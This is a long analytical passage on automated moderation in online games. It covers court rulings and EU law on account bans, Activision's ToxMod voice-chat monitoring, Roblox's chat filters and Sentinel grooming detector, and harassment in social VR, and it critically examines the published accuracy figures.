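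Other Brazilian courts have reasoned similarly. In a case about a WhatsApp account, TJDFT, the court of Brazil's Federal District, held that a platform must identify the concrete fact behind a ban, and that citing a "possible violation" is not enough. In 2023 a court in Santa Catarina ordered Riot to restore another Valorant account that it had blocked without giving significant reasons, according to bo3.gg's *The supreme court of the state of Santa Catarina has ordered Riot* (2023). A small-claims judge in São Paulo went further and thought a permanent block could be an abusive penalty even though the user had apparently broken the rules by sharing downloaded games. The judge's reason, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazilian small claims court prohibits console operator from blocking video game console*, was that the user had no chance to defend himself or put things right.

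Players do not always win, though. The Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo's *Apelação Cível nº 1000327-74.2022.8.26.0286* (2024) unanimously rejected the appeal of a banned Dragon Ball Legends player in a case involving disconnections from matches. One of the two winners in 2026 was a lawyer and the other a law student, which suggests that free courts help most when people know how to use them.

### The Digital Services Act

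The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users more detailed rights. It covers companies that serve people in the EU, even if the companies are based elsewhere. Their duties depend on the type of service, and online platforms have more duties than other hosting services. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public.

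Article 14 requires a company to explain in its terms, in plain language, what restrictions it places on the information users provide and how it enforces them, including any use of algorithms and human review. The company must also enforce these restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately.

Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes content or suspends an account must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts the service relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated means and the ways to challenge the decision. Online platforms must also send these statements to a public EU database. The reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible and allow the user to challenge the decision effectively. The explanation Ault received in Toronto, "Doesn't follow our rules", would clearly fall short.

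Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms and exempt most small companies. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint is well founded. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, a user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, usually for free or a small fee. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body cannot force it to lift a ban.

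Facebook and Instagram fall under all four articles. If software alone rejected Camille Hanson's appeal in Portugal, Meta broke Article 20. Meta's message that she could not request another review was misleading at best, since Article 21 let her take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body. In October 2025, the European Commission had already provisionally found that Meta's appeal systems did not let users explain their side or send evidence.

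Whether the Act covers a ban for cheating in a game is much less clear. Article 17 applies when the company acts because "information provided by" the user is illegal or breaks the company's terms, and Articles 14, 20 and 21 have essentially the same limit. A ban for an abusive message or an obscene character name easily qualifies, but a ban for using an aimbot, a program that aims for the player, may not.

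A player could argue that every mouse movement is information sent to the game's server, and that the Act is meant to protect people from arbitrarily losing an account, whatever reason the operator gives. The operator could reply that hosting means storing information at the user's request, and that the studio collects telemetry such as mouse movements for its own purposes. It could add that the ban is for a program on the player's computer or a way of playing, not for something the player posted. The operator's reading seems to fit the Act's wording better, although the player's fits its purpose.

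If the operator is right, a player banned from ARC Raiders for cheating has no right to reasons under Article 17 or to a human decision under Article 20, while a player suspended for an insult in the chat may at least be entitled to reasons. For Articles 20 and 21, the player would also have to show that the game is an online platform, and a shooter in which people only talk to their teammates may not spread anything to the public. The Act therefore protects people best in the worlds most like social media, such as Second Life, where residents build much of what others see and many more disputes are about information that residents provided.

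### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies whether or not a player posted anything, because telemetry linked to a player's account is personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

An ARC Raiders ban appears to meet the "solely automated" condition if software imposes it and staff review it only on appeal. The WARDOGS ban does not, because a moderator checked it first. But a token check does not exempt a company from Article 22. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court treated Uber's deactivation of drivers for suspected fraud as automated because staff involvement was little more than symbolic.

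The effect of the ban is harder to judge. The Uber drivers lost income, and a professional player such as FormaL could make the same argument. A casual player loses a hobby, some purchases and perhaps contact with friends. Those losses might be too small to qualify, but the threshold may not be very high. The case behind the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on automated decisions began when a phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

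Even if the ban has a significant effect, the operator can rely on an exception for automated decisions necessary to perform a contract. It could plausibly argue that it cannot offer millions of people a fair game without automatic bans. It must still let the player obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Embark's ordinary appeals offer a version of this. Its February policy allows no appeal against hardware bans, which would be hard to defend if Article 22 applies.

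The ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, dealt with the explanation owed to people in such cases. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held in February 2025 that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but a company might meet this requirement by telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome.

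Explaining what would have changed the result is helpful for a credit score, because someone can learn that a higher income would have got them the contract. In anti-cheat work, the same explanation would help cheat makers evade detection by showing them exactly how much less perfect the aim must be. The court did consider secrecy, but in relation to trade secrets and other people's data. A company that objects to disclosure must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

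This right to an explanation is strongest for decisions that fall under Article 22. An operator that has a competent person review every ban before imposing it may take the ban outside Article 22 and owe the player less of an explanation. The streamer in WARDOGS, whose ban was a human mistake, would have had a weaker claim to an explanation than somebody banned by software alone.

A player can also ask for a copy of their data. One Battlefield 6 player did this under the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR after a permanent ban in May 2026, according to a post in the EA forum thread *Abandon all hope, ye who banned here*. The player says that EA's anti-cheat data contained 234 rows, each listing only a start time, an end time, a date, an internet address and a game number, with no detections or scores. EA's accompanying text named three grounds for the ban, including boosting (artificially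 raising an account's rank or progress) and excessive killing of teammates. This is one angry player's account, but if it is accurate, the request revealed the accusations and login times but not the evidence behind the ban.

### Disclosure and security in court

Lawyers for the games industry expect more of these disputes. *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave of Games* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, argues that bans now do people more harm than they used to. Competitive players can lose their rankings, streamers their income, and others item collections that took years and a lot of money to build. Studios also keep their detection methods secret, often for good reasons, and players who cannot see how a decision was made are more likely to think it arbitrary and sue.

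A lawsuit puts this secrecy at risk because American courts have a stage called discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other. Fenwick expects players to ask for detection methods, training practices, enforcement figures and internal discussions of false positives. The internal discussions would be far more useful to a player than the detection methods. For example, an email in which engineers worry that a model flags too many people with unusual controllers could decide a case, yet be of little use to cheat makers.

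Fenwick advises studios to check whether human review is meaningful, whether they document appeals and apply their standards consistently, how long they keep records, and whether their terms of service describe their automated systems accurately. It does not think studios need to reveal every detail of those systems. The advice is meant to reduce companies' legal risk, but most of it would also benefit players.

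Courts can also reduce the conflict by limiting who sees the evidence. A judge can examine the details of a detection in private, or let an independent expert see them under a duty of confidentiality, while the player learns only the date of the match and the general kind of violation. The EU court's procedure for trade secrets could allow this. The Brasília panel was stricter because it wanted records that the player, too, could understand, but it asked only for the minimum needed to support one ban, not for the design of the whole system.

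Either solution depends on someone having kept records. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft loses Brazilian court case after telling hacked Xbox user to re-purchase* describes another small-claims ruling, again known from a screenshot that the user posted. The court gave Microsoft 15 days to restore a suspended account or face fines, and awarded about $400 in damages. With sums this small, a company may find it cheaper to lose occasionally than to document every ban. But Riot lost in Brasília because it did not show the court the records behind its ban, and a company that keeps no records would have the same problem, even though it may think that keeping fewer is safer because it will have less to hand over in discovery.

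## Call of Duty: a machine that listens to voice chat

Team shooters have voice chat because players can't type while they aim. Some players use it to shout slurs at strangers, and for years Activision depended on other players to report them. In August 2023 it began testing ToxMod, a program that analyzes voice conversations. According to Activision's *Call of Duty Takes Aim at Voice Chat Toxicity* (2023), the test started in North America, in English, in the games Modern Warfare II and Warzone. On 10 November, when Modern Warfare III came out, Activision extended ToxMod to the rest of the world except Asia-Pacific.

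Modulate, the Boston start-up that makes ToxMod, began with software that changed the sound of a player's voice. *Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025) recounts that game studios asked whether the software could make every woman sound like a man, to spare women harassment. Mike Pappas, Modulate's chief executive, did not want innocent players to have to hide who they were, and the company used its models to detect abuse instead.

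### From sound to report

Pappas says that an hour of audio costs as much to process as millions of text tokens (words or pieces of words). To reduce this cost, ToxMod analyzes speech in stages.

A lightweight first stage checks the sound for early signs of trouble without recording or transcribing every word. Pappas's examples are someone shouting or crying, someone falling unusually quiet, and an unknown adult drawing a child into a private conversation. ToxMod analyzes the conversation closely only when such a sign appears, using the words, volume, emotion and apparent intention. Its models then classify the speech by type of harm, such as cultural hate speech, sexual vulgarity or violent speech. ToxMod ranks the incidents by severity and sends them to Activision.

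The first stage saves money and protects some privacy, but the later stages cannot catch what it misses. If a player makes a racist remark in a calm voice and nobody reacts, the first stage may not pass the audio on for closer analysis.

### Who decides on the penalty

When the test began, Activision wrote that ToxMod "only submits reports" and that Activision determines how to enforce its rules. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat* took this to mean that, in theory, a person would judge each case before any penalty. Activision had not quite promised that, because its statement would also be true if its own software muted players whenever a report reached a certain severity.

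Activision's other documents do not settle the matter. A support page states that all infractions go through "a thorough review process by the security team" before enforcement. The *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy* promises only that the team validates its detection *methods* before enforcement, which it could do without hearing the clip that got a particular player muted. *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) describes ToxMod as part of a "detection layer" that feeds Activision's own enforcement systems, but does not mention how many cases a person hears.

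Olaizola Rosenblat describes an invented case in which an extremist tries to recruit a 13-year-old. The system immediately restricts the recruiter's chat and sends a moderator a recording and transcript to review. This would be a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but an invented case is weak evidence of what Activision does.

The number of penalties doesn't show whether a person reviews each case either. The January edition of Activision's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) reports more than 2 million accounts penalized for voice chat since the test began, or roughly 13,000 a day. If each case took two minutes, reviewers would need about 440 hours a day, or 55 eight-hour shifts, which Activision could afford. The documents establish that Activision chooses the rules and the penalties, but not that a person listens before a player loses access to voice chat.

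### What the published results measure

Modulate and Activision have published several figures on ToxMod's success. The earliest come from the North American test, for which Modulate (2024) reports a 25% fall in exposure to toxic speech. Most of the others come from Activision's progress reports, including the October edition of its *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024).

| Result | Published by | Compared with |
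|---|---|---|
| 25% less exposure in Modern Warfare II and Warzone | Modulate, June 2024 | Not stated in the summary |
| About 50% fewer players exposed to severe abuse | Activision, January 2024 | Modern Warfare III's launch in November 2023 |
| 43% less exposure to disruptive voice chat | Activision, October 2024 | January 2024 |
| 67% fewer repeat offenders in Modern Warfare III and Warzone | Activision, October 2024 | Before a change in enforcement in June 2024 |
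| 80% of penalized players did not reoffend | Activision, October 2024 | Nothing |
| Repeat offense rates down 43% in Black Ops 6 and 38% in Warzone | Activision, November 2025 | December 2024 |

The 50% fall and the later 43% fall cannot be combined to conclude that less than 30% of the original abuse remained, because the first is in players who heard severe abuse and the second is in exposure to disruptive voice chat in general. Olaizola Rosenblat's synopsis also dates the 50% fall to between August and October 2023, which cannot be right if it happened in a game released in November, as both companies state.

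Exposure can fall for reasons other than better behavior. Players may move to a private Discord call or learn which words to avoid, and ToxMod would then detect less. Updating the model could also change the count. Activision doesn't describe a similar group of players without moderation, so it is unclear how much exposure would have fallen anyway after the game's release.

The test did include such a comparison, but for a different outcome. Olaizola Rosenblat, who interviewed Pappas, reports that player retention was 28% higher where ToxMod was running than where it wasn't. She doesn't explain how Activision chose the places with moderation. If their players were already more loyal, that could explain the difference. Activision could test whether moderation improves retention by acting on ToxMod's reports in some randomly chosen regions for a few weeks and only counting them in others, though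 this would leave some abuse unpunished.

Another problem with the figures on repeat offenders is that muted players cannot offend by voice, and some players may leave. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Kocielnik, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied penalties in Modern Warfare II and found that moderation reduced disruptive behavior and also discouraged disruptive players from taking part. An operator may be happy with either result, but only the reduction in disruptive behavior means that anyone has reformed.

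In 2023 Activision reported that only 20% of players did not reoffend after a first warning. This is hard to compare with the later figure of 80%, because it predates ToxMod and concerns warnings rather than voice chat penalties, and Activision gives no common period over which it followed the players. Windows Central's *Activision releases a Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* describes separate research in which 16–18% of players punished over names or chat reoffended within a month, which makes the 80% at least plausible. Some players reacted to penalties by becoming more abusive.

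Player reports are a poor substitute for monitoring voice chat directly. According to Modulate, ToxMod found actionable evidence in only about 23% of these reports. The other 77% weren't necessarily malicious, since ToxMod may have missed the abuse or been unable to process the language. Activision says only one in five users reported the abuse that ToxMod detected.

### Choosing whom to listen to

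Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) have used ToxMod's data for two more careful studies, which Mark F. (2025) summarizes in *CalTech x Activision Research* on Modulate's website. In one, *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025) tested a way for an operator to save money by monitoring only some players in each match.

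The method is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of unfamiliar machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. An operator faces a similar choice when deciding which players to monitor. Listening to a player costs money and may find no abuse, but either way the operator learns more about which kinds of player to monitor in future.

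The algorithm estimates the probability of abuse, $\hat{p}$, from eight facts known before the match. They include the player's skill, the presence of friends on the team and recent reports against the player. The operator listens if

$$\hat{p} + \delta s > c,$$

where $s$ is the uncertainty of the estimate, $\delta$ is the weight the operator gives to learning more, and $c$ is the cost of listening relative to the value of finding a case. An unlikely offender may therefore still be worth monitoring if the estimate is very uncertain. The algorithm updates its estimates once a day.

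Morrier and colleagues ran the algorithm on records from Modern Warfare III's first month, which covered 207 million player-matches (one player in one match). By monitoring 30% of these, it found 72% of the cases that ToxMod had flagged. The best alternative, which monitored players at random and then kept monitoring anyone it had caught once, found 48%. Circumstances predicted abuse better than a player's record did.

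Mark F. calls this an improvement in "detection accuracy", which is misleading because the algorithm only chose where to listen, and ToxMod judged each conversation as before. The researchers also assumed ToxMod's flags were correct, so abuse it missed did not count, while a joke it wrongly flagged counted as a success.

If Activision used this method, two players who said the same thing could face very different risks of punishment. With other factors held constant, having a friend on the team was associated with almost five times the odds of a flag. Each report against a player in the previous 24 hours was associated with about 29% higher odds, so a group could get a rival monitored more closely by filing false reports. Activision's enforcement policy forbids malicious reporting, but it can be enforced only when someone recognizes that the reports are malicious.

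### How abuse affects play

The other study, *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2025), estimated how abuse affects the players who hear it. Mahmassani works for Activision. Simply comparing players who heard abuse with those who didn't could mislead, because a bad match can make players both swear and quit. Exposing players to abuse at random would be unethical.

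The researchers instead compared players according to whom they happened to be matched with. Some players end up in a match with people who were often abusive in earlier matches with others. If players matched with such people tend to stay away from the game longer afterwards, the abuse is a likely cause. Economists call this the instrumental variable method.

Hearing abuse from one opponent during a lost match delayed the player's next match by about 61 hours, compared with an average wait of about four hours. After a win, the delay was 24 hours. Abuse from teammates added 16 or 17 hours, but abuse from friends who had chosen to play together had no statistically significant effect. But hearing a friend use toxic language raised a player's own chance of using it by 60 to 69 percentage points, compared with about two points for a stranger on the same team.

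These estimates are useful but far from exact. The method assumes that people with abusive records affect others only through what they say. If they also play in a more irritating way, the estimated effect of their speech will include the effect of their play. Technical faults also deleted the record of who heard 34.6% of the flagged speech, though the researchers argue that this probably did not bias the results.

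The two studies imply different priorities for monitoring. The bandit algorithm would tend to monitor players who are with friends, because ToxMod flags them more often. But abuse between friends is the least likely to drive away the players who hear it, so an operator that mainly wanted to keep players would concentrate on opponents.

### Banter, reclaimed words and accents

The finding about friends is also some evidence that ToxMod flags banter, since people who trade insults for fun have no reason to stop playing. But friends may also be insulting someone else together, and that abuse can do harm even if the friends enjoy it.

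Modulate claims that ToxMod can distinguish malice from friendly joking. It later used ToxMod to identify helpful speech, such as advice to teammates and attempts to calm a quarrel, in Warzone between December 2025 and February 2026. Modulate reported only aggregate patterns, which do not show how often the model misclassifies a joke as an attack.

Reclaimed words are harder to judge because the same word can be a slur from one speaker and a greeting from another. Modulate says that ToxMod considers how other people in the conversation react, without identifying anyone's ethnicity, and rates the n-word much more severely when it clearly offends someone. This is better than a list of banned words, but a lone target may be too afraid to react. Activision's published rules are stricter. They prohibit "culturally charged language" with no exception for reclaimed words, so players cannot tell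 from them how ToxMod will rate such a word.

Accents and dialects could cause errors at both stages. A model trained mostly on one way of speaking may get the words wrong in another, or classify animated speech as angry. Modulate responds that it trained its model on speech from people of many backgrounds, but neither its summary nor Activision's progress reports give an error rate for any dialect, or an overall one. To measure errors by dialect, the companies could have speakers of each dialect identify a set of harmless clips, then compare how many ToxMod flags in each set.

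In the Caltech data from the bandit study, ToxMod flagged about 0.037% of player-matches, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than that overall. But if it wrongly flagged even one harmless player-match in 10,000, about 27% of its flags would be false. Like the error rate for Embark's device users, the rate for speakers of one dialect could be much higher than the average.

When players speak a language ToxMod doesn't support, its more likely error is to miss abuse altogether, so a bilingual player can avoid detection by switching to one. In November 2025 Activision listed English, Spanish, Portuguese, French and German for voice, with Italian to follow. Its text filter had covered 20 languages a year earlier. Activision had announced Spanish and Portuguese voice support from 10 November 2023, but according to both Caltech papers, ToxMod still supported only English in the following month,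 so their data probably counted insults in Spanish as harmless speech.

### A mute without an appeal

A player whom ToxMod has misheard has little chance of getting the mistake corrected. The usual penalty is a mute, and Activision accepts appeals only against permanent bans. It states on its appeals page that it will overturn those only if somebody had hacked the account. It evidently makes exceptions, since it lifted the ban on the professional player FormaL after blaming its own detections.

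European law may not help muted players much. Activision's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency Report 2025* shows that the company accepts some duties under the Act. But the Act's duty to give a statement of reasons covers information stored at a user's request, and players do not ask Activision to store a live conversation. Someone muted for saying an obscene word aloud would therefore have a weaker claim to a statement than someone punished for using the same word as a username.

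Activision also has less reason for secrecy here than in its anti-cheat work. Telling players which sentence led to a mute would reveal little about how ToxMod works, and they already know what they said. Sending the whole recording could expose other people's conversations, but a transcript of only the player's own words would avoid this and would often be enough to reveal transcription errors.

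## Roblox and social virtual reality: moderating text, speech and gesture

Roblox is an online platform where people play games built by other users. Many of its users are children. Roblox (2025) counted an average of 6.1 billion chat messages and 1.1 million hours of speech a day. At one second per message, about 212,000 moderators would need an eight-hour shift to read one day's chat. The platform had grown to 123 million daily users by the second quarter of 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Advances Safety Goals While Expanding AI Team* (2026).

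Roblox sets the rules and uses AI models for most moderation decisions. A filter checks text before other players see it, and a classifier checks speech as players talk. A program called Sentinel searches longer stretches of chat for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to exploit them.

### The text filter

Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a chat filter with three parts. Fixed rules let Roblox block new phrases within minutes in response to news events. Small models, each good at a narrow task, check for things like forbidden words. These models are fast but perform poorly on changing slang, so since March 2026 the filter has sent messages they classify with low confidence to much larger models, which can use more context. Roblox concedes that very large models are too slow for live chat and often increase false positives, so this design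 probably works only if the small models classify most messages on their own.

The filter used to replace all forbidden text with a row of hash marks. Since March it has rewritten profanity instead, so that "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!", and it notifies everyone in the chat that the text has changed. Other violations still become hash marks. Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* predicted that the rewriting would be controversial. It could be, because a mistaken rewrite can make a player appear to say something they never meant, rather than just hiding their message.

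One of the filter's models looks for personal information, such as phone numbers, because a request for it can be the first step towards more serious harm. This model handles 370,000 messages a second at peak times. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2025) reports that it has 98% recall in English conversations, and Roblox credits the larger models with a twentyfold cut in the cases the filter misses. Roblox gives no false-positive rate for the filter as a whole, but even a rate of 0.1% would block about six million harmless messages a day.

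### The voice classifier

Checking speech before others hear it would delay the conversation, so Roblox's voice classifier responds afterwards, within 15 seconds, usually with a warning on the speaker's screen. Players who carry on can lose access to voice chat. Unlike Modulate, whose ToxMod system is used in Call of Duty, Roblox has released versions of its classifier for anyone to download and test.

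Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) introduces the third version of the company's voice safety classifier, which covers 30 languages and eight kinds of violation. Roblox trained it on about 250,000 hours of speech labelled by machines and 29,000 hours labelled by people. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 61% of violations, weighted by how much people speak each language on Roblox. Roblox's published results for the model vary widely between languages.

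| Language | Violations caught (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% |

Because Roblox set the false-positive rate at 1% in every language, the precision figures depend heavily on how much abuse the test recordings contained. The published numbers imply that about 3% of the English clips and 20% of the Polish clips were abusive. If only 0.5% of clips in live English chat were abusive, precision would fall from 68.5% to about 25%, meaning about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

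The system that Roblox itself uses handles up to 10,000 clips a second, most of them harmless. At the same false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 clips a second at peak times. That may be tolerable if a flag leads to a warning, but it would be much harder to defend if a single flag led to a suspension.

After Roblox launched the first version with its warnings, abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than half in the United States. The drop is encouraging, though some players may have stopped reporting abuse because they could see that software was already responding.

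### Sentinel

A filter that checks one message at a time will miss most grooming, because friendly questions become suspicious only when someone keeps asking them. Roblox (2025) explains how Sentinel, which has run since late 2024, is designed to detect such patterns.

Sentinel first converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this with two collections of examples. One contains ordinary chat from users with long, clean records, and the other contains excerpts from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment. The second collection had only about 13,000 examples in 2025, because confirmed cases are rare. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

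$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The result is close to 1 when two messages have similar meanings. Sentinel gives a higher risk score to messages that are closer to the harmful examples than to the ordinary ones, and ignores messages that resemble neither.

It then looks at all of a user's recent scores together. An average would hide a few dangerous messages among hundreds of harmless ones, so Sentinel measures skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula is

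$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}\right)^3.$$

If 97 of a user's messages score 0 and three score 1, the average is only 0.03, but the skewness is about 5.5. A user with 9,700 zeros and 300 ones has the same skewness, so sending more messages does not by itself raise it. If half the scores were 1, however, the skewness would be zero. That is presumably why Sentinel also flags users whose messages strongly resemble the harmful examples overall.

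Trained analysts, many of them former FBI or CIA agents, review flagged cases before any penalty, and their decisions add new examples to the collections. According to its documentation (Roblox, 2025), the software favors recall over precision, so the analysts should expect to read and dismiss many innocent conversations. ROOST, an organization that shares open-source safety tools, reports that version 2.0 also lets reviewers see what triggered a flag.

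In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organization that collects such reports. Sentinel accounted for 35% of the cases that Roblox detected in that period, and for nearly 70% in the year to August 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Both percentages leave out undetected cases, so they don't measure recall. Roblox has not published Sentinel's precision or recall.

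### Blocking speech and punishing it

Bartle distinguished between making theft impossible in a world's code and forbidding it in the licence agreement. The text filter is similar to the first approach because it blocks forbidden messages before anyone receives them, whereas the voice classifier enforces a rule that players can still break.

Blocking a slur keeps other users from reading or hearing it, which a warning sent afterward cannot do. But a sender who sees only a row of hash marks can't tell which rule the message broke, or whether the filter made a mistake. Roblox has tried to fix this by adding explanatory warnings. In its experiments, warnings and short time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6%.

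Appealing a blocked message is also of little use, because the conversation has usually moved on before anyone could review it. A player can at least contest a punishment, and Roblox's voice warnings name the policy and offer an appeal. The two methods overlap because a rewritten message still counts as a violation. Repeated violations bring harsher penalties, so a seemingly trivial filter mistake could later contribute to a suspension.

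Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives the best available figures on how often people are involved in moderation. Roblox took 2.56 million measures in the EU on its own initiative in 2025, excluding cases that began with a user's report, and software alone took 71% of them. The total almost certainly excludes filtered chat too, since *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found some 88,000 partly hidden messages in recordings of four games. If filtered messages counted as decisions, the share that reached a person would be close to zero.

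EU users filed 3.13 million appeals that year, and Roblox fully or partly reversed its decision in 13% of them. The rate was 32% for removed content and 11% for suspended or closed accounts, and Roblox restored accounts or lifted suspensions in nearly 296,000 cases. These are not error rates, because the users who appeal include many guilty ones and leave out many innocent ones. Roblox deserves some credit for publishing these totals, since Embark does not publish its own.

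The median appeal took less than an hour. Roblox says it uses people for appeals, which is possible at this speed. If each review took two minutes, about 36 people working eight-hour shifts could handle the EU's daily appeals. Very few users went on to independent dispute bodies, which received 247 complaints and decided 89, including 27 at least partly against Roblox. Roblox reports that it implemented 51.9% of outcomes.

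Roblox's explanations for moderation decisions can lack detail. Its *Statement of reason details* (2026), an entry about a developer tool in the EU's public database, records a case in which software both detected the violation and made the decision. The entry names the rule against terrorism and violent extremism, but its only explanation is that Roblox found the content "to be in violation of Roblox Terms of Use". A developer could not tell from this what to change or dispute.

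### Serious harm that gets through

Kaushik and colleagues provide the strongest independent evidence that the filter misses serious harm. In 2024 and 2025, they recorded the chat window on public servers and converted the video into about two million messages from 105,000 users. These messages had all already passed through the filter. A language model flagged suspicious stretches of 50 messages, and the researchers read several hundred of these stretches. They confirmed 322 as unsafe, including 54 of the 80 they checked for grooming. Others contained threats, harassment or requests for personal information. The filter often caught single explicit words but missed harm that developed over several messages.

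The study cannot show how common such conversations are. In a test on 2,000 conversations that people had labelled, the language model found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of its flags were correct. At those rates, it would flag more than twice as many conversations as were unsafe. Kaushik and colleagues call their findings a lower bound because the model missed so many unsafe conversations, but that holds only for the cases the researchers confirmed by reading them.

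Their recordings also cannot show what Sentinel did, because it alerts investigators instead of hiding messages. A conversation that stayed on screen may still have led to a report.

Roblox has since made it harder for adults and children to talk to each other. It told the British regulator Ofcom that since January 2026 every user has had to pass a facial age check before chatting, and that users can generally talk only to people of similar ages and to trusted friends. The age estimates are wrong by 1.4 years on average for under-18s, which is enough to put some children in the wrong group. Unlike filtering words, preventing contact does not depend on a model recognizing a groomer's intentions.

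Reuters' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026) reports that Australia's internet regulator found adults could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Adults and children could also interact on forums outside the games. Roblox gave the regulator a legally binding promise to improve its protections. In the same month, Hawley and Durbin (2026) told the company that a US Senate subcommittee had opened an investigation into child safety on the platform.

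NCMEC has also received more reports from the public about sadistic exploitation on Roblox than Roblox has filed. Roblox (2026) replied that NCMEC had given it only the totals, and that in some cases all that happened on Roblox may have been a suggestion to move to another service. That could explain part of the gap, but such suggestions break Roblox's rules, and its filter is supposed to block them.

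### Harmless talk that gets blocked

Roblox openly accepts that it blocks some harmless speech. It trains its systems to miss as few violations as possible, "erring on the side of removing anything" that might break a rule, and says it knows this frustrates users. This is a reasonable choice for a platform with so many children, but it makes the lack of a reported false-positive rate more important.

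Two published figures suggest that the filter hides many messages that are not clear violations. Roblox said it had detected violations in as little as 0.01% of content in 2024. In the recordings by Kaushik and colleagues, the filter hid at least part of 4.3% of messages, more than 400 times that rate. The figures are not directly comparable, because chat in the four recorded games may be unusually rowdy and Roblox's figure also covers images and sound. Still, either Roblox does not count most filtered messages as violations, or the filter is far more active in these games than elsewhere. Independent reviewers could estimate how many of the hidden messages were harmless only if Roblox let them read a random sample of the originals.

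Where the models are weak, Roblox may have to choose between leaving chat poorly moderated and blocking all of it. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reports that Roblox has disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates. This prevents abuse in chat but also blocks all innocent conversations there.

### Movement, distance and touch

Players can also break rules through what their avatars wear or do. In 2026 Roblox introduced a system that analyzes speech, avatar behaviour and the surrounding scene together. It closes about 5,000 servers a day, according to Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?* (2026). Fox News reports that the system initially targeted problematic avatars and inappropriate drawings. Each server runs one copy of a game, so closing it also interrupts players who did nothing wrong. If the average closed server held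 15 people, the closures would affect about 75,000 players a day.

Movement matters even more in social virtual reality (VR), where people meet through headsets and their avatars can copy their head and hand movements. Users can harass others by groping their avatars, blocking their way or standing too close. *HarassGuard* (2026) observes that such harassment can feel more real and distressing than abuse on older platforms, because people identify with their virtual bodies.

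Distance between avatars is the easiest part to control automatically. In 2022 Meta introduced a personal boundary in Horizon Worlds, its social VR platform, to keep avatars about four feet apart. Such a boundary works like Bartle's coded ownership, since no one has to judge whether a stranger meant harm by coming closer. But it cannot stop an obscene gesture from across the room, and it prevents friends from hugging unless they can turn it off.

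Judging a gesture requires more context. *HarassGuard* uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to detect physical harassment. Two friends who are play-fighting may look just like an attacker and a victim. The difference is consent, which the friends may have given days earlier or in a private conversation. A model that flagged every play-fight would therefore often be wrong, even though it was consistent.

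*Safety vs. Social Image* (2026) describes earlier interviews in which 39 social VR users said that AI moderation judged consistently at scale but often misread context and amplified bias. These are users' impressions, so they do not show how often a working system makes mistakes.

*Safety vs. Social Image* also criticizes recent detection research for treating harassment as largely the same for everyone and overlooking disabled people's experiences. Someone who copies a disabled person's way of moving may be mocking them, even though each movement looks innocent. A model could also mistake a disabled person's involuntary movement for a rude gesture. A human moderator can ask both people what happened, but one who arrives later may need a recording, because a gesture leaves no chat message.

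## A language model as game master: keeping the world's state and applying its rules

The systems in Call of Duty and Roblox evaluate how players treat one another. In a role-playing game, someone also has to decide what happens in the fictional world, because players can attempt anything they can describe.

A turn starts when a player states an action, such as "I take the key from the table". The game master decides whether the action is possible, since there may be no key. If it is possible but risky, the rules may call for a dice roll. The game master then works out what has changed and narrates it, and the next player acts in the changed world. A language model can do some or all of this work. The same loop can run worlds whose characters are all AI programs, as in Concordia, a research tool from Google DeepMind.

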